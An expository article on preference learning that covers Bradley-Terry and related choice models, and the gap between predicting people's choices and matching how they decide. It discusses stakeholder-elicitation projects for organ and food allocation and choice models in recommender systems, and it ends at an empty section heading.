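# Preference learning from human choices: how learned models are checked against the way people decide

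## Choice models and decision processes

Preference learning means estimating what people favour from their choices, rankings or ratings. Designers of AI systems use it when they cannot specify in advance what a system should do, but can find people who recognise a better outcome when they see one. The designers show these people options, record their choices, and fit a choice model, which is a formula that gives the probability of each possible choice. The fitted model then guides the AI system in cases that no person has judged.

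The options differ from field to field. A transplant programme might describe two people who both need a kidney and ask who should get the one available. A question that asks which of two options is better is a pairwise comparison, and putting such questions to people whom the system will affect is stakeholder elicitation. A recommender system shows films or posts and treats a click as a choice. For a language model, the options are usually two answers to the same prompt, and the chooser is an annotator, someone paid or asked to compare outputs for training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores outputs, and then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point. This method is called reinforcement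 learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It relies on comparisons because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

After data collection ends, the system uses the model's numbers without further input from people, so it matters in which ways the model resembles them.

### Utility and the Bradley-Terry model

Most choice models assign each option a number, its utility, to represent how much the chooser favours it. Utility in this sense need not measure happiness or welfare. The usual way to turn two utilities into a probability is the Bradley-Terry model:

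P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

When options A and B have equal utility, the probability of choosing A is one half. As A's utility rises further above B's, the probability approaches 1 along an S-shaped curve, the logistic function. It is 0.73 when A's utility is higher by 1 and 0.95 when it is higher by 3.

Suppose that patient A has one dependent and would gain ten years of life from a transplant, while patient B has three dependents and would gain eight years. Suppose also that the chooser's utility is a weighted sum, with 0.5 for each dependent and 0.2 for each year:

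u(A) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.5

u(B) = 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.1

B scores 0.6 higher than A, so the probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + exp(0.6)), or about 0.35. A chooser who faced the same question a hundred times, with no memory of earlier answers, would pick A about 35 times. The weights also imply that one dependent counts for as much as two and a half years of life.

In practice, nobody knows the weights beforehand, so the modeller estimates them from the recorded choices by maximum likelihood. Under the weights above, a choice of B has probability 0.65 and a choice of A has probability 0.35. The modeller multiplies these probabilities over all the recorded choices and adjusts the weights to maximize the product. Liu and colleagues show that when utility is a weighted sum, this amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two options, which here are −2 dependents and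 +2 years. The same method works for a reward model, except that thousands of numbers computed by a neural network replace dependents and years.

Because the formula uses only differences in utility, choices cannot determine its absolute level. Adding 10 to every patient's utility changes no prediction. A single pair of patients determines even less, since weights of 0.9 and 0.6 also put B ahead by exactly 0.6. Only pairs with other combinations of features can distinguish these weights from the original ones. Statisticians use the term identifiability for whether the data could single out one explanation, even if there were an unlimited amount of it.

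Several people developed versions of the model. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone was studying how people compare weights, shades of grey and handwriting samples. He began *A Law of Comparative Judgment* from the fact that one observer judges the same pair differently on different occasions. He supposed that each item triggers an internal response that fluctuates around a most common value, and that the observer reports whichever response is higher at that moment. In his simplest version, the fluctuations are normally distributed with the same spread for every item. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) credits the logistic version to Ernst Zermelo, who proposed it for chess results in 1929. Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it independently in 1952, and Duncan Luce's 1959 theory of choice leads to the same formula. The normal and logistic versions give very similar results in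 practice.

The approach is appealing because it needs only one number per item to predict the outcome of every pair. In a taste test that Bradley analyses, tasters compared four variants of a product in 372 pairings. The fitted model predicts that the second variant will beat the first in about 116 of their 140 meetings, and it won 112. The model also gives the third variant a 0.62 chance of beating the fourth, although nobody had tasted those two against each other.

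Thurstone left open what the internal response was. He wrote that readers could think of it as psychical, neural, chemical or electrical, since the law did not depend on the answer. The mathematics now used to train reward models began as a way to measure the outcome of a comparison without a theory of how people make it.

### Predicting a choice and describing how someone made it

A person's decision process is the steps they take to get from the information in front of them to a choice, including what they ignore and how they combine the rest. Process fidelity is the degree to which a model uses the same information and steps as the person it describes. It differs from predictive accuracy, which is the share of choices not used to fit the model that the model predicts correctly.

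A model can predict every choice in a dataset and still misdescribe how the person decides. For example, a person might always choose the patient with more dependents and compare years of life gained only to break a tie. If every patient in the data would gain between 1 and 20 years, a weighted sum with 20 points per dependent and 1 point per year will always favour the same patient as this person, because one extra dependent outweighs the largest possible difference in years, which is 19. Yet the model trades years against dependents in every comparison, which the person never does. This difference affects predictions only for patients outside that range. If one patient would gain 30 years and another has one more dependent but would gain only 5, the model favours the first patient, while the person would choose the second.

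Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) observe in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* that most builders of preference-learning tools don't assume a particular process by which people decide. They pick a class of formulas, fit it to people's choices, and judge the result by its predictions.

A model can match a person's decision process at three levels. The first is the information used, such as whether the model and the person both use the fact that someone has dependents, and whether both use the actual number. The second is the rule for combining that information, which might weigh every feature or stop at the first decisive one. The third is how the decision unfolds over time, such as what the person reads first, what they go back to and when they stop.

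*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) showed that a model can match people's choices without matching how they make them. It contrasted two ways to decide. A person can total each option's score and then compare the totals, such as 2.5 for patient A and 3.1 for patient B. Or the person can compare the patients one feature at a time, noting that A is behind by 1.0 on dependents and ahead by 0.4 on years, for a net deficit of 0.6. Both methods give the same difference for every possible pair, so no number of choices could reveal which one someone used. Evidence about the method has to come from other data, such as records of what people look at or how long they take to respond. The drift-diffusion model predicts response times together with choices by treating a decision as noisy evidence that builds up to a boundary.

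### Heuristics

A heuristic is a simple decision rule that ignores part of the information. Psychologists have catalogued many, and people interviewed about kidney allocation describe using several of them. These rules can give quite different answers from the weighted sum when applied to patients A and B.

Tallying means counting the features that favour each option, ignoring the size of each advantage, and choosing the option with more. B is ahead on dependents and A on years, so they are tied at one feature each and another feature is needed to decide between them. If A has also waited longer, A wins by two to one.

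Some people apply a threshold that turns the number of dependents into a category, either "none" or "any". For them, A and B tie on that feature, so A's two extra years decide the case and they choose A, even though the weighted sum favoured B.

Someone who decides by one prominent feature chooses the option that does better on the most important feature on which the two differ. They choose B if dependents matter most to them and A if years matter most, in which case dependents don't affect the choice.

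Cousins and colleagues divide decision-making into two steps. A person first edits each feature, by simplifying it, rescaling it or dropping it, and then combines the edited features into a choice. A threshold is an editing rule, whereas tallying and the prominent-feature rule are ways of combining features. The Bradley-Terry formula is therefore compatible with some heuristics. A modeller can apply a threshold by coding dependents as 0 for none and 1 for any, then compute utilities from the coded values. A weighted sum of the raw numbers cannot reproduce that threshold. A neural network could learn it from enough choices, but Cousins and colleagues point out that the network would represent the rule in a form that does not explain how the person decided.

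### What the formula assumes about people

The standard formula gives each option a single, stable utility, whatever features go into it. Choices may vary between occasions, but only as noise around a fixed difference in utility, which should not depend on how someone asks the question. Preference reversals are the classic evidence against this. A person chooses a fairly safe bet over a long shot, then puts a higher price on the long shot. *The causes of preference reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) traced the effect mainly to the switch between choosing and pricing, and especially to people overpricing bets with a small chance of a large payoff. Payoffs weigh more heavily when people name a price than when they choose. Utilities fitted to such a person's choices would therefore give the wrong prices, and vice versa.

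Pooling people's answers adds the assumption that everyone shares the same utilities. Bradley and Terry's original paper included a small experiment in which two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. The first diet won one of its ten comparisons with one judge and seven of ten with the other. The pooled totals for the three diets were 8, 12 and 10 wins, which suggests near indifference even though neither judge was close to indifferent.

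When the formula covers more than two options, as in Luce's theory, it also assumes that the odds between any two of them stay the same whatever else is available. Suppose that a patient C, identical to B in both features, joins the example. To keep the odds between A and B fixed, the model has to cut A's chance of being chosen from 0.35 to 0.22. A person who sees the problem as "more years or more dependents" might well still choose A 35% of the time and divide the rest between B and C.

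In pairwise comparisons, the same assumption means that A's utility does not depend on which item A is compared with. Thurstone thought that an unusually fine specimen of handwriting tends to make the one beside it look worse, but he judged this effect slight for complex items and set it to zero to simplify his equations. Bradley reports that the model usually fits data on food and consumer products well, and that when it fails, one or more of the items often have a characteristic that the others lack. Cousins and colleagues are more critical of the classical assumptions, citing decades of experiments in which people systematically violate them when they compare options or when the context changes.

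Transitivity has drawn the most dispute. If a person tends to choose X over Y and Y over Z, then X must have a higher utility than Z, and the person must tend to choose X over Z. In the Bradley-Terry model the preference for X over Z must also be at least as strong as either of the other two. A person who tallies can break this requirement with no noise at all. Consider three patients:

| Patient | Dependents | Years gained | Years waited |
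|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Y | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Z | 1 | 10 | 2 |

X beats Y on dependents and years gained, Y beats Z on dependents and years waited, and Z beats X on years gained and years waited, which forms a cycle that no assignment of utilities can reproduce.

Tversky tried to produce circular preferences in the laboratory. He drew up five gambles, from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, and showed the chances as sectors of a disc, so that neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. He expected some people to ignore small differences in probability and choose the larger prize, but to switch to the better odds when the difference was plain. He tested 18 Harvard students in a preliminary session and selected eight who seemed to choose this way. These eight then judged every pair 20 times over five weeks. One of them preferred each gamble to the next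 one down the list in 75 to 85 per cent of trials. If those four percentages were Bradley-Terry probabilities, the first gamble should have beaten the last more than 99 per cent of the time, but it won only 15 per cent of the time. By Tversky's test, five of the eight violated transitivity significantly, and those he interviewed were almost certain that their preferences were consistent.

He repeated the exercise by having students compare college applicants on intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. He again selected the students who seemed likely to show the pattern (15 out of 36) and matched the profiles to the size of difference each student tended to overlook. About 31 per cent of the triples were circular, compared with the 20 per cent expected from transitive preferences with random variation.

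Tversky also proved that even people who use all the information they are given can make intransitive choices. Someone might compare options feature by feature, convert each difference into an advantage and add up the advantages. With three or more features, this person's choices are certain to be transitive only if every advantage is proportional to the difference. If a gap of four years counts for more than twice as much as a gap of two, the person's choices among some of the possible options will form a cycle.

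Researchers still disagree about how often people have intransitive preferences, such as preferring A to B and B to C, but C to A. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and argued that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences was lacking. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Violations of transitive preference* (2024), which reanalysed Tversky's gamble experiment and four replications, with 116 participants in all. Better statistical methods reduced the number of significant violators in Tversky's data from five to three, but across the five studies, models that predict intransitive choices gave the best account of 30 to 35 per cent of participants, depending on the method. Tversky designed the gambles to elicit intransitive choices, so this share does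 not indicate how common such choices are in everyday decisions.

Ranyard and colleagues also tested which decision process produced the intransitive choices. They compared a threshold rule of the kind Tversky had used to construct his gambles with a model in which people weigh every difference, large or small. Likelihood tests favored the weighing model for 23 of the intransitive participants and the threshold rule for two, and were inconclusive for nine. Most of these participants were probably not using the threshold rule, even though it had correctly predicted where the intransitive choices would appear.

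## Learning from stakeholders' choices in moral and allocation decisions

Stakeholder elicitation turns many people's answers into one rule for a system. The designers choose which features to describe, write comparisons that vary those features, fit a model to the answers, combine different people's views, and put the result to use. Four projects show how this works in decisions about who should live, or who should receive an organ or a food donation.

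Edmond Awad and colleagues built the Moral Machine to study how people judge moral dilemmas. The website asks visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and someone will die either way. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues used the answers to build a system that could make the choice itself (*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, 2017). Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues worked on kidney exchanges, where patients with willing but incompatible donors trade donors with one another (*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, 2020). Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries (*WeBuildAI*, 2019). The most recent project, by Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, concerns donor hearts (*Preference Elicitation for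 Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, 2026).

| Decision | People who answered | Fitted model | What the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | 1.3 million website visitors | A weighted sum for each person, then an average | Whether the average agrees with a vote among the individual models |
| Kidneys | 289 online workers | One Bradley-Terry score for each of eight types of patient | Who receives a kidney in simulation |
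| Food donations | 23 donors, recipients, volunteers and staff | A weighted sum for each person, then a vote | Predictions, participants' acceptance, and results on past donations |
| Hearts | 26 people from academic communities | A weighted sum for each person, then an average | Predictions, rival language-model methods, and results in simulation |

### Choosing the features and the questions

A feature that the designers leave out cannot affect the fitted rule, so Freedman and colleagues first asked people which features to include. They had 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job platform, name four attributes that a kidney allocation policy ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age came up 80 times as something to consider, although the instructions had used it as an example. Health-related behaviour came up 53 times, general health 44 times and dependents 18 times.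 The researchers kept the top three and gave each two values. Age was 30 or 70, health-related behaviour was one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and general health was either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem.

This produces eight types of patient and 28 possible pairs, and a second group of 289 workers judged every pair. Their answers reveal little about how people decide, because in 19 of the 28 pairs one patient is better on at least one feature and worse on none. In those pairs, a weighted sum, a tally and a rule based only on the most important difference all favour the same patient. Because the design uses only two ages, the answers also do not show whether a person counts every year or cares only whether the patient is past 60.

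Lee and colleagues took their features from earlier interviews with people involved in the charity. They chose eight, including travel time, the poverty rate in the recipient's neighbourhood and the number of weeks since the recipient last received a donation. They left out the type of organisation because it might suggest the race, gender or age of its clients and prompt biased answers.

The Moral Machine describes each group of potential victims by 22 features. Two record whether the group is inside the car and whether it is crossing legally, and the other 20 count how many of each type of character it contains, such as female doctors, male athletes or dogs. Some dilemmas isolate one contrast, such as old people against young people, while others mix the characters at random.

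### Fitting the models

Noothigattu and colleagues fitted Thurstone's version of the choice model separately to each visitor's answers. Each option's typical utility is a weighted sum of the 22 features and the total number of characters, so each model has 23 weights. But each visitor answered only about 14 questions, which leaves many sets of weights that fit equally well.

Even unlimited answers would not determine all the weights, because the total number of characters is the sum of the 20 character counts. Adding 1 to the weight on the total and subtracting 1 from the weight on every character changes no prediction. The fitted weights therefore cannot show whether someone considered the number of lives or each character in turn.

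The researchers tested the fitting step on artificial voters whose true weights they knew. With ten features and 30 answers per voter, the fitted models led to the same group decision as the true weights in 84.3 per cent of cases, rising to 92.4 per cent with 100 answers per voter. The researchers acknowledge that 14 answers may be too few for accurate individual models, and point to later work that improved predictions by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution.

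Participants in the food project answered 40 to 50 questions in their first session, and 13 of them later answered another 50 to 100. Lee and colleagues used the same kind of model, a weighted sum, which predicted better than the neural networks, decision trees and other methods they tried.

Freedman and colleagues pooled everyone's answers and fitted a single Bradley-Terry model. They report a score for each type of patient, which is the exponential of the utility in the earlier formula. The probability of choosing A over B is therefore A's score divided by the sum of both scores. A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drinks has a score of 1, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission has 0.24, so the model predicts that about 81 per cent of people would choose the first patient.

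The share of people who choose one patient over another does not show how much more that patient's transplant is worth. Noothigattu and colleagues consider this the main limitation of the kidney project. If 90 per cent of people choose a young patient over an old one, the young patient's transplant need not be worth nine times as much to society, because everyone might agree that the advantage is small. Freedman and colleagues raised the same concern and tested whether it mattered. They replaced the patients' scores with nearly equal ones in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, and the simulated exchange matched almost the same proportions of each type of patient.

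### Combining people's views

Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the weights from 1.3 million people's models in advance, because a car about to crash would not have time to consult them all. The car would choose the option with the highest utility under the average weights. The researchers prove that, if the averaged model describes the spread of opinion, this option would win or tie for first under any voting rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support.

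To check the averaging, the researchers drew 3,000 test dilemmas and compared the averaged model's choice with the winner of a simulated vote among the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2 per cent of dilemmas with two options and 95.1 per cent of those with ten. Averaging the models therefore loses little, but the test does not show that the models represent the visitors. The researchers point out that nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen together in a new dilemma.

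An average can hide disagreement. If 60 per cent of people give a weight of 1 to sparing passengers and 40 per cent give it −1, the average is 0.2, and the minority is overruled in every dilemma decided by this feature. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) criticises the system for averaging people's weights, and argues that the problems remain when people within each group also differ.

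Lee and colleagues kept the individual models and combined their rankings by vote. For each donation, every model ranks all the possible recipients. Under the Borda rule, the last recipient on a list gets no points, the next one up gets one point, and so on. The recipient with the most points overall comes first. All but one of the participants thought some groups should have more influence than others. On average, they gave 46 per cent of the votes to the charity's staff, shared among three people, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors.

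### Putting the rule to use

The fitted rules in these three projects have limited roles. Noothigattu and colleagues intend their rule only for cases where the car has no technical way to avoid a crash and the law does not determine what it should do.

In the kidney project, the algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants and uses the scores only to choose between equally large solutions. In simulations of five years of daily matching, about 62 per cent of patients found a match with or without the scores. With the scores, the most favoured type of patient found a match nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the change was among patient-donor pairs with blood types that are hard to match. Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights in a real exchange. They say that would require patient profiles with more than two ages, expert advice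 for the people judging them, and input from patients, donors and surgeons.

The food project's software shows a human dispatcher the 12 highest-ranked recipients, with reasons, and the dispatcher decides. Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations and assumed that its first choice always received the food. The less-favoured half of the organisations would have received about 20 per cent of the donations, compared with 5 per cent under the dispatchers. The median trip would have fallen from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. The comparison may overstate the algorithm's advantage, since the simulation included only some of the practical constraints dispatchers faced.

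### Asking about outcomes in heart transplantation

The current US policy for adult hearts sorts patients into 68 priority tiers by medical urgency, blood type and distance from the donor, then ranks patients within each tier by waiting time. For lungs, the US now uses a score that adds up weighted patient attributes. To help set such weights, organisers ask people which of two attributes matters more.

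Zilberstein and colleagues object that questions about individual patients or attributes mix up what people want the system to achieve with how it should achieve it. Their participants instead compared the results of whole policies. This is one of their questions, with the average weight that participants turned out to give each outcome:

| Outcome | Option A | Option B | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
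| Years of life gained per donor heart | 9.7 | 10.4 | 0.37 |
| Patients without a transplant who survive a year on the waiting list | 53.5% | 67.4% | 0.28 |
| Patients who receive a transplant within a year | 77.1% | 75.2% | 0.12 |
| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities | 62.6% | 57.2% | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match | 26.0% | 26.8% | 0.10 |
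| Average miles travelled per heart | 854 | 805 | 0.04 |

Participants could choose A, B or "too close to call". The fitted utility is again a weighted sum of the outcomes, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with weights that add up to 1.

The researchers chose a weighted sum before they collected any answers, partly because of a mathematical result. They prove that if a person's utility can be any function that never falls when an outcome improves, finding the best policy for just two people could require a number of questions that grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. A weighted sum makes the problem small enough for a short survey.

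The software chooses the questions in two stages. It starts with every possible set of weights. If a participant prefers B in the table, it discards the weights under which A would score higher, then picks a new question that cuts through the middle of the remaining sets. After 30 questions, it switches to a list of millions of imaginary outcome profiles, each of which would score highest under one set of weights. The participant compares a small sample of them, and the software removes every profile that can no longer score highest. It repeats this until one profile is left, and uses the weights for that profile as the final weights. If the participant's answers follow a weighted sum without error, these weights are certain to be close to the true ones.

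Twenty-six people completed the survey, answering an average of 40 questions each, with a range of 17 to 74. The researchers excluded another 22 who gave up early. The survey went to members of academic communities, and 14 of the 26 had doctorates, so the weights may not reflect the views of patients, donor families or surgeons.

The researchers averaged the participants' weights and searched for a policy that would score highly under that average. They first computed the best allocation for past months, as if they had known in advance which donors and patients would appear. They then trained a neural network to imitate those decisions using only the information available at the time.

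In a simulation based on US records from April to December 2019, the new policy achieved 95 per cent of the utility of the best allocation in hindsight, while the current US policy achieved 66 per cent. The years of life gained per heart rose from 4.5 to 10.1, and the transplant rate for disadvantaged communities rose from 58.8 to 66.2 per cent. The average distance hearts travelled also rose, from 610 to 731 miles.

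Most of this gain did not depend on the survey. A simple policy that gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in years of life reached 92 per cent without using anyone's weights. The researchers calculated these percentages using the same average weights they had used to train their policy. The 95 per cent figure therefore shows that the trained policy matches those weights well, but if the weights misrepresent the participants, it does not accurately measure how well the policy serves the participants.

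### Testing the weighted sum

At the end of the survey, each participant answered ten more questions, which the researchers chose at random and did not use for fitting. The weighted sum predicted 75.8 per cent of the answers, or 80.0 per cent without the 12 that were "too close to call".

Zilberstein and colleagues also report accuracy with a margin for error. With a margin of 0.1, a prediction counts as correct even if the model gives the option the participant didn't choose a higher utility, as long as the difference is no more than 0.1. This raises the second figure to 93.6 per cent. Under the average weights, the utility of B in the table is about 0.08 higher than that of A, so the prediction would still count as correct if a participant with those weights chose A.

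The researchers then looked for signs that a weighted sum was too simple. Participants could explain their answers in writing, and 13 did so at least once. A language model predicted each person's ten final answers from their earlier choices and explanations. A second version also received the fitted weights and the weighted sum's prediction. A third version used the weighted sum when the predicted gap was larger than 0.1 and the second version otherwise. The researchers ran each version with three language models.

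The weighted sum predicted 82.3 per cent of these 13 people's answers. The language models predicted between 64.6 and 73.1 per cent on their own, and at most 79.2 per cent when given the fitted weights. With those weights, they could have matched the weighted sum by copying its prediction, so departing from it lowered their accuracy overall.

This is evidence that a weighted sum is a reasonable way to predict answers to this kind of question, but weaker evidence that nothing predicts better. Thirteen people gave 130 answers, so the gap between 82.3 and 79.2 per cent amounts to four answers. Two of the three language models were small, and the newest did best on its own, so a stronger model might close the gap. It is also unclear how much room for improvement there was, because people do not always give the same answer when researchers repeat a kidney allocation question.

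The test provides even less evidence about how participants decided. Someone who chose B in the table may have weighed all six outcomes, counted advantages (B is ahead on four of the six), or looked only at years of life or only at survival on the waiting list (B is ahead on both). A model with suitable weights would predict B in each of these cases, and the researchers fitted no simpler rule for comparison.

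The language models did not provide a test of such rules either, because their instructions told them to look for thresholds and for small differences that a person ignores, but also to estimate how much weight the person put on each outcome. They may have failed because participants did weigh everything, because the explanations left out what mattered, or because the models used the explanations poorly. A more direct test would fit a tally, a threshold rule and a single-outcome rule to each person's answers and compare them with the weighted sum on questions where their predictions differ.

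### Letting participants inspect their models

The food project came closest to checking the decision process because Lee and colleagues asked participants whether the fitted model represented their thinking. After the first round of comparisons, 15 participants also wrote their own scoring rules by assigning points to each feature. They later saw graphs of the learned model and their own rule, without being told which was which, and reviewed the cases where either one differed from the other or from their answers. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule.

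On 50 new comparisons, the learned models predicted 83 per cent of answers on average and the written rules 78 per cent, but five people preferred their own rule. Four of them felt that their rule handled the features better and that the learned model had picked up patterns they disagreed with, such as a steady preference for larger organisations. The fifth worked for a recipient organisation. The learned model predicted 90 per cent of his answers and his own rule 76 per cent, but he distrusted his answers and thought that a policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case decisions.

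People can approve a graph of weights without having used those weights to decide. In interviews about kidney allocation, people describe steps that a weighted sum leaves out. Participants in the food project also thought aloud as they answered, but the researchers used these recordings to study the participants' experience. They judged the models by the models' predictions and by what participants said about the models.

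Writing a rule also changed how some people decided. One volunteer had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones. While writing the rule, the volunteer concluded that size should not matter, and then answered a new set of comparisons to test that principle. A member of the charity's staff found that the comparisons made her think about daily operations, especially travel time, whereas writing a rule led her to favour poorer areas. She chose the learned model because she judged that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

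## Choice models in recommender systems

In the allocation projects, people answered questions written by researchers. Recommender systems learn mostly from ordinary use, such as what people click, how long they watch and what they buy. The system picks the options each time a page loads and treats what the user does next as a choice among them. Designers can collect far more choices this way than through surveys, but watching a video to the end doesn't necessarily mean that the person thought it was worth the time.

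### Learned factors and softmax choice

A large service has millions of users and thousands of items, and most users have never tried most items, so it cannot estimate each user's utility for each item from that user's history with the item. A factor model instead gives every user and every item a short list of numbers, called factors. It calculates a user's utility for an item by multiplying the user's first number by the item's first number, doing the same for the rest, and adding the results.

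Suppose there are two factors, and a user has the numbers 1 and 0.5. A thriller with 1.2 and 0.2 then has a utility of 1 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.3 for this user. A comedy with 0.2 and 1.2 has a utility of 0.8, and a documentary with −0.5 and 0.4 has −0.3. Doing something else has a utility of 0 by convention. The softmax formula turns these numbers into probabilities:

P(option) = exp(utility of the option) / sum of exp(utility) over all the options

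The user picks the thriller with probability 0.48, the comedy with 0.29 and the documentary with 0.10, and does something else with 0.13. With two options, the softmax is the Bradley-Terry model. With more, it keeps that model's assumption that the other items on the page don't affect the odds between any two. Some versions also divide every utility by a "temperature", including the model of online shoppers in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025). A temperature of 0.5 would raise the thriller's probability to 0.67, and a very high one would make all four options nearly equally likely.

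The utility is still a weighted sum, as in the food and heart projects, but the features are learned from the choices instead of being chosen by a person. The fitting procedure adjusts the users' and items' numbers together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each learned feature, or factor, may correspond to something viewers would recognise, such as suspense, or to nothing they could name. The choices also don't determine the numbers uniquely, since doubling every user's first number and halving every item's first number changes no prediction. The factors are therefore poor evidence about what a person paid attention to, even if they predict choices well.

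Designers also have to decide which behaviour counts as a choice. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). A shop can count purchases. Netflix researchers count a title as chosen if someone watches it for a set number of minutes.

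### Separating recommendation from liking

People tend to watch what a service puts in front of them, and the service puts in front of them what it expects them to watch. If someone watches a recommended thriller, the record does not show whether taste or placement was responsible. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, a study of Netflix that first used the model on 2025 viewing data, separate the two by adding a term to the utility:

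utility = match between user and title + bonus for placement + random noise

Each title has its own bonuses for appearing in the home page's large banner, top 25 positions and top 100. Because people can also search, the softmax covers the whole US catalogue of about 7,000 titles, plus the option of watching nothing on Netflix that day. A neural network computes each user's factors from their viewing history, giving more weight to some past titles than others, so a person's estimated tastes can change from day to day.

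The researchers fitted the model to 35 days of viewing by about two million people. They could estimate the bonuses because Netflix varies some recommendations at random to learn, so two people with the same history may see a title in different places. If the model accounts for all the data the recommender used about them, the remaining difference in viewing reflects placement.

The researchers checked this assumption with a separate experiment. For five weeks, each of eight groups of about a million users saw more of one category, such as unscripted shows, and less of others. The researchers measured how much viewing moved to other titles, and how much left Netflix, when some titles became less prominent. They then fitted the model to users outside the eight groups and used it to predict these shifts. Its predictions correlated with the measured shifts at 0.86. This is a harder test than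 predicting more choices of the same kind, because a model that had not separated taste from placement would have predicted poorly when the placement changed.

In the model's simulations, replacing Netflix's recommender with a basic factor model would reduce the number of days on which people watch something by 4 per cent. Showing everyone the most popular titles would reduce it by 12 per cent, and random recommendations by 16 per cent.

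Zielnicki and colleagues also compared people who received a recommendation for a title with average users who did not. The first group was much more likely to watch it. About 51 per cent of the gap arose because they would have been more likely to watch it anyway, and 7 per cent was the effect of a recommendation on an average user. The other 42 per cent arose because the recommendation had a larger effect on the people who received it. That last share depends partly on the formula, in which a bonus of 1.1 raises a 0.1 per cent chance of watching to 0.3 per cent and a 2 per cent chance to 5.8 per cent. Because the bonus is the same for everyone, the model cannot represent someone who likes thrillers but ignores recommendations.

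The bonus also combines two steps in a viewer's decision, becoming aware of a title and expecting to enjoy it, because a recommendation can affect both. A version in which recommendations only affected which titles people considered did worse in the researchers' checks, which is some evidence that both steps matter. Because the model does not separate them, Zielnicki and colleagues decline to say how much users benefit from the extra viewing.

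### Recommendations that change their own evidence

A recommender that retrains on recent behaviour learns partly from choices it influenced. Barlacchi and colleagues simulated this using the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers. Simulated shoppers sometimes picked from the recommendations and otherwise chose for themselves by a softmax, and the recommender retrained on the results. Over time, individual shoppers bought a wider range of products, while total sales became concentrated on fewer products. Anyone who treated the later data as a record of independent tastes would overestimate how much people wanted the popular products.

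Recommendations can also change users' tastes. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyse an algorithm that assumes fixed preferences while its users are gradually drawn towards whatever it recommends. Under some conditions it still learns what the population likes. If it experiments too little, it can push users towards polarised tastes. Its predictions might then be accurate because users had moved towards the recommendations, so their accuracy would be weak evidence of what users liked at the start.

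### Use without value

Even if people's tastes were stable and the model corrected perfectly for placement, the learned utility would still measure what people choose to consume. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) present a model in which what people choose differs from what they value. They compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may be hoping that someone will move the bowl.

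Researchers have modelled a user who goes through a stream of posts or videos one at a time. With probability p, which they call the content's "moreishness", an impulsive process carries the user straight on to the next one. Otherwise a reflective process decides whether to stay, allowing for the chance that impulse will take over again. The reflective process also decides whether to open the app at all, and the researchers treat its judgement as what the user really wants.

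After each video, the user still has an appetite for more with probability q. While the appetite lasts, a video is worth v on average. Every video also costs 1, which is the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time. Once the appetite has gone, further videos are worth nothing and still cost 1, but the user keeps watching until the impulse fails. The averages are:

steps watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

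net value = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

Here 1/(1 − q) is the number of videos the user wants, and p/(1 − p) is the number they watch after they have had enough.

Suppose item X is a chain of short clips with q = 0.8, p = 5/6 and v = 2.2. Users want five clips and gain 1.2 from each, or 6 in total, but then watch five more and lose 1 on each, so X takes 10 steps and is worth 1 to them. Item Y is a cookery series with q = 0.75, p = 0 and v = 1.75. Users watch four episodes, gain 0.75 from each and stop, so Y takes 4 steps and is worth 3. A system that ranks by viewing time puts X first, even though Y is worth more to users.

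More viewing data of the same kind would not fix this ranking, because content that differs in value to users can have the same average viewing time. Content with q = 0.9 and p = 0 would also keep users watching for 10 steps on average, but with the same v of 2.2 it would be worth 12 to them instead of 1.

The model can also explain why some people use a service heavily and then delete their accounts. If the platform makes X more moreish, viewing time rises until p reaches 6/7, where users watch 11 clips on average and gain nothing overall. Beyond that point, a visit is worse than staying away, so users stop coming and viewing time drops to zero.

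The mismatch can also arise without impulse. For example, a long series of instructional videos can hold people for longer than one short video that would have served them better. Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement is a good guide to value if no content is very moreish and all of it is worth about the same per step. They did not fit their model to viewing records, so it explains how heavy use and low value can occur together, but not how often they do.

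### Temptation and the alternatives to a platform

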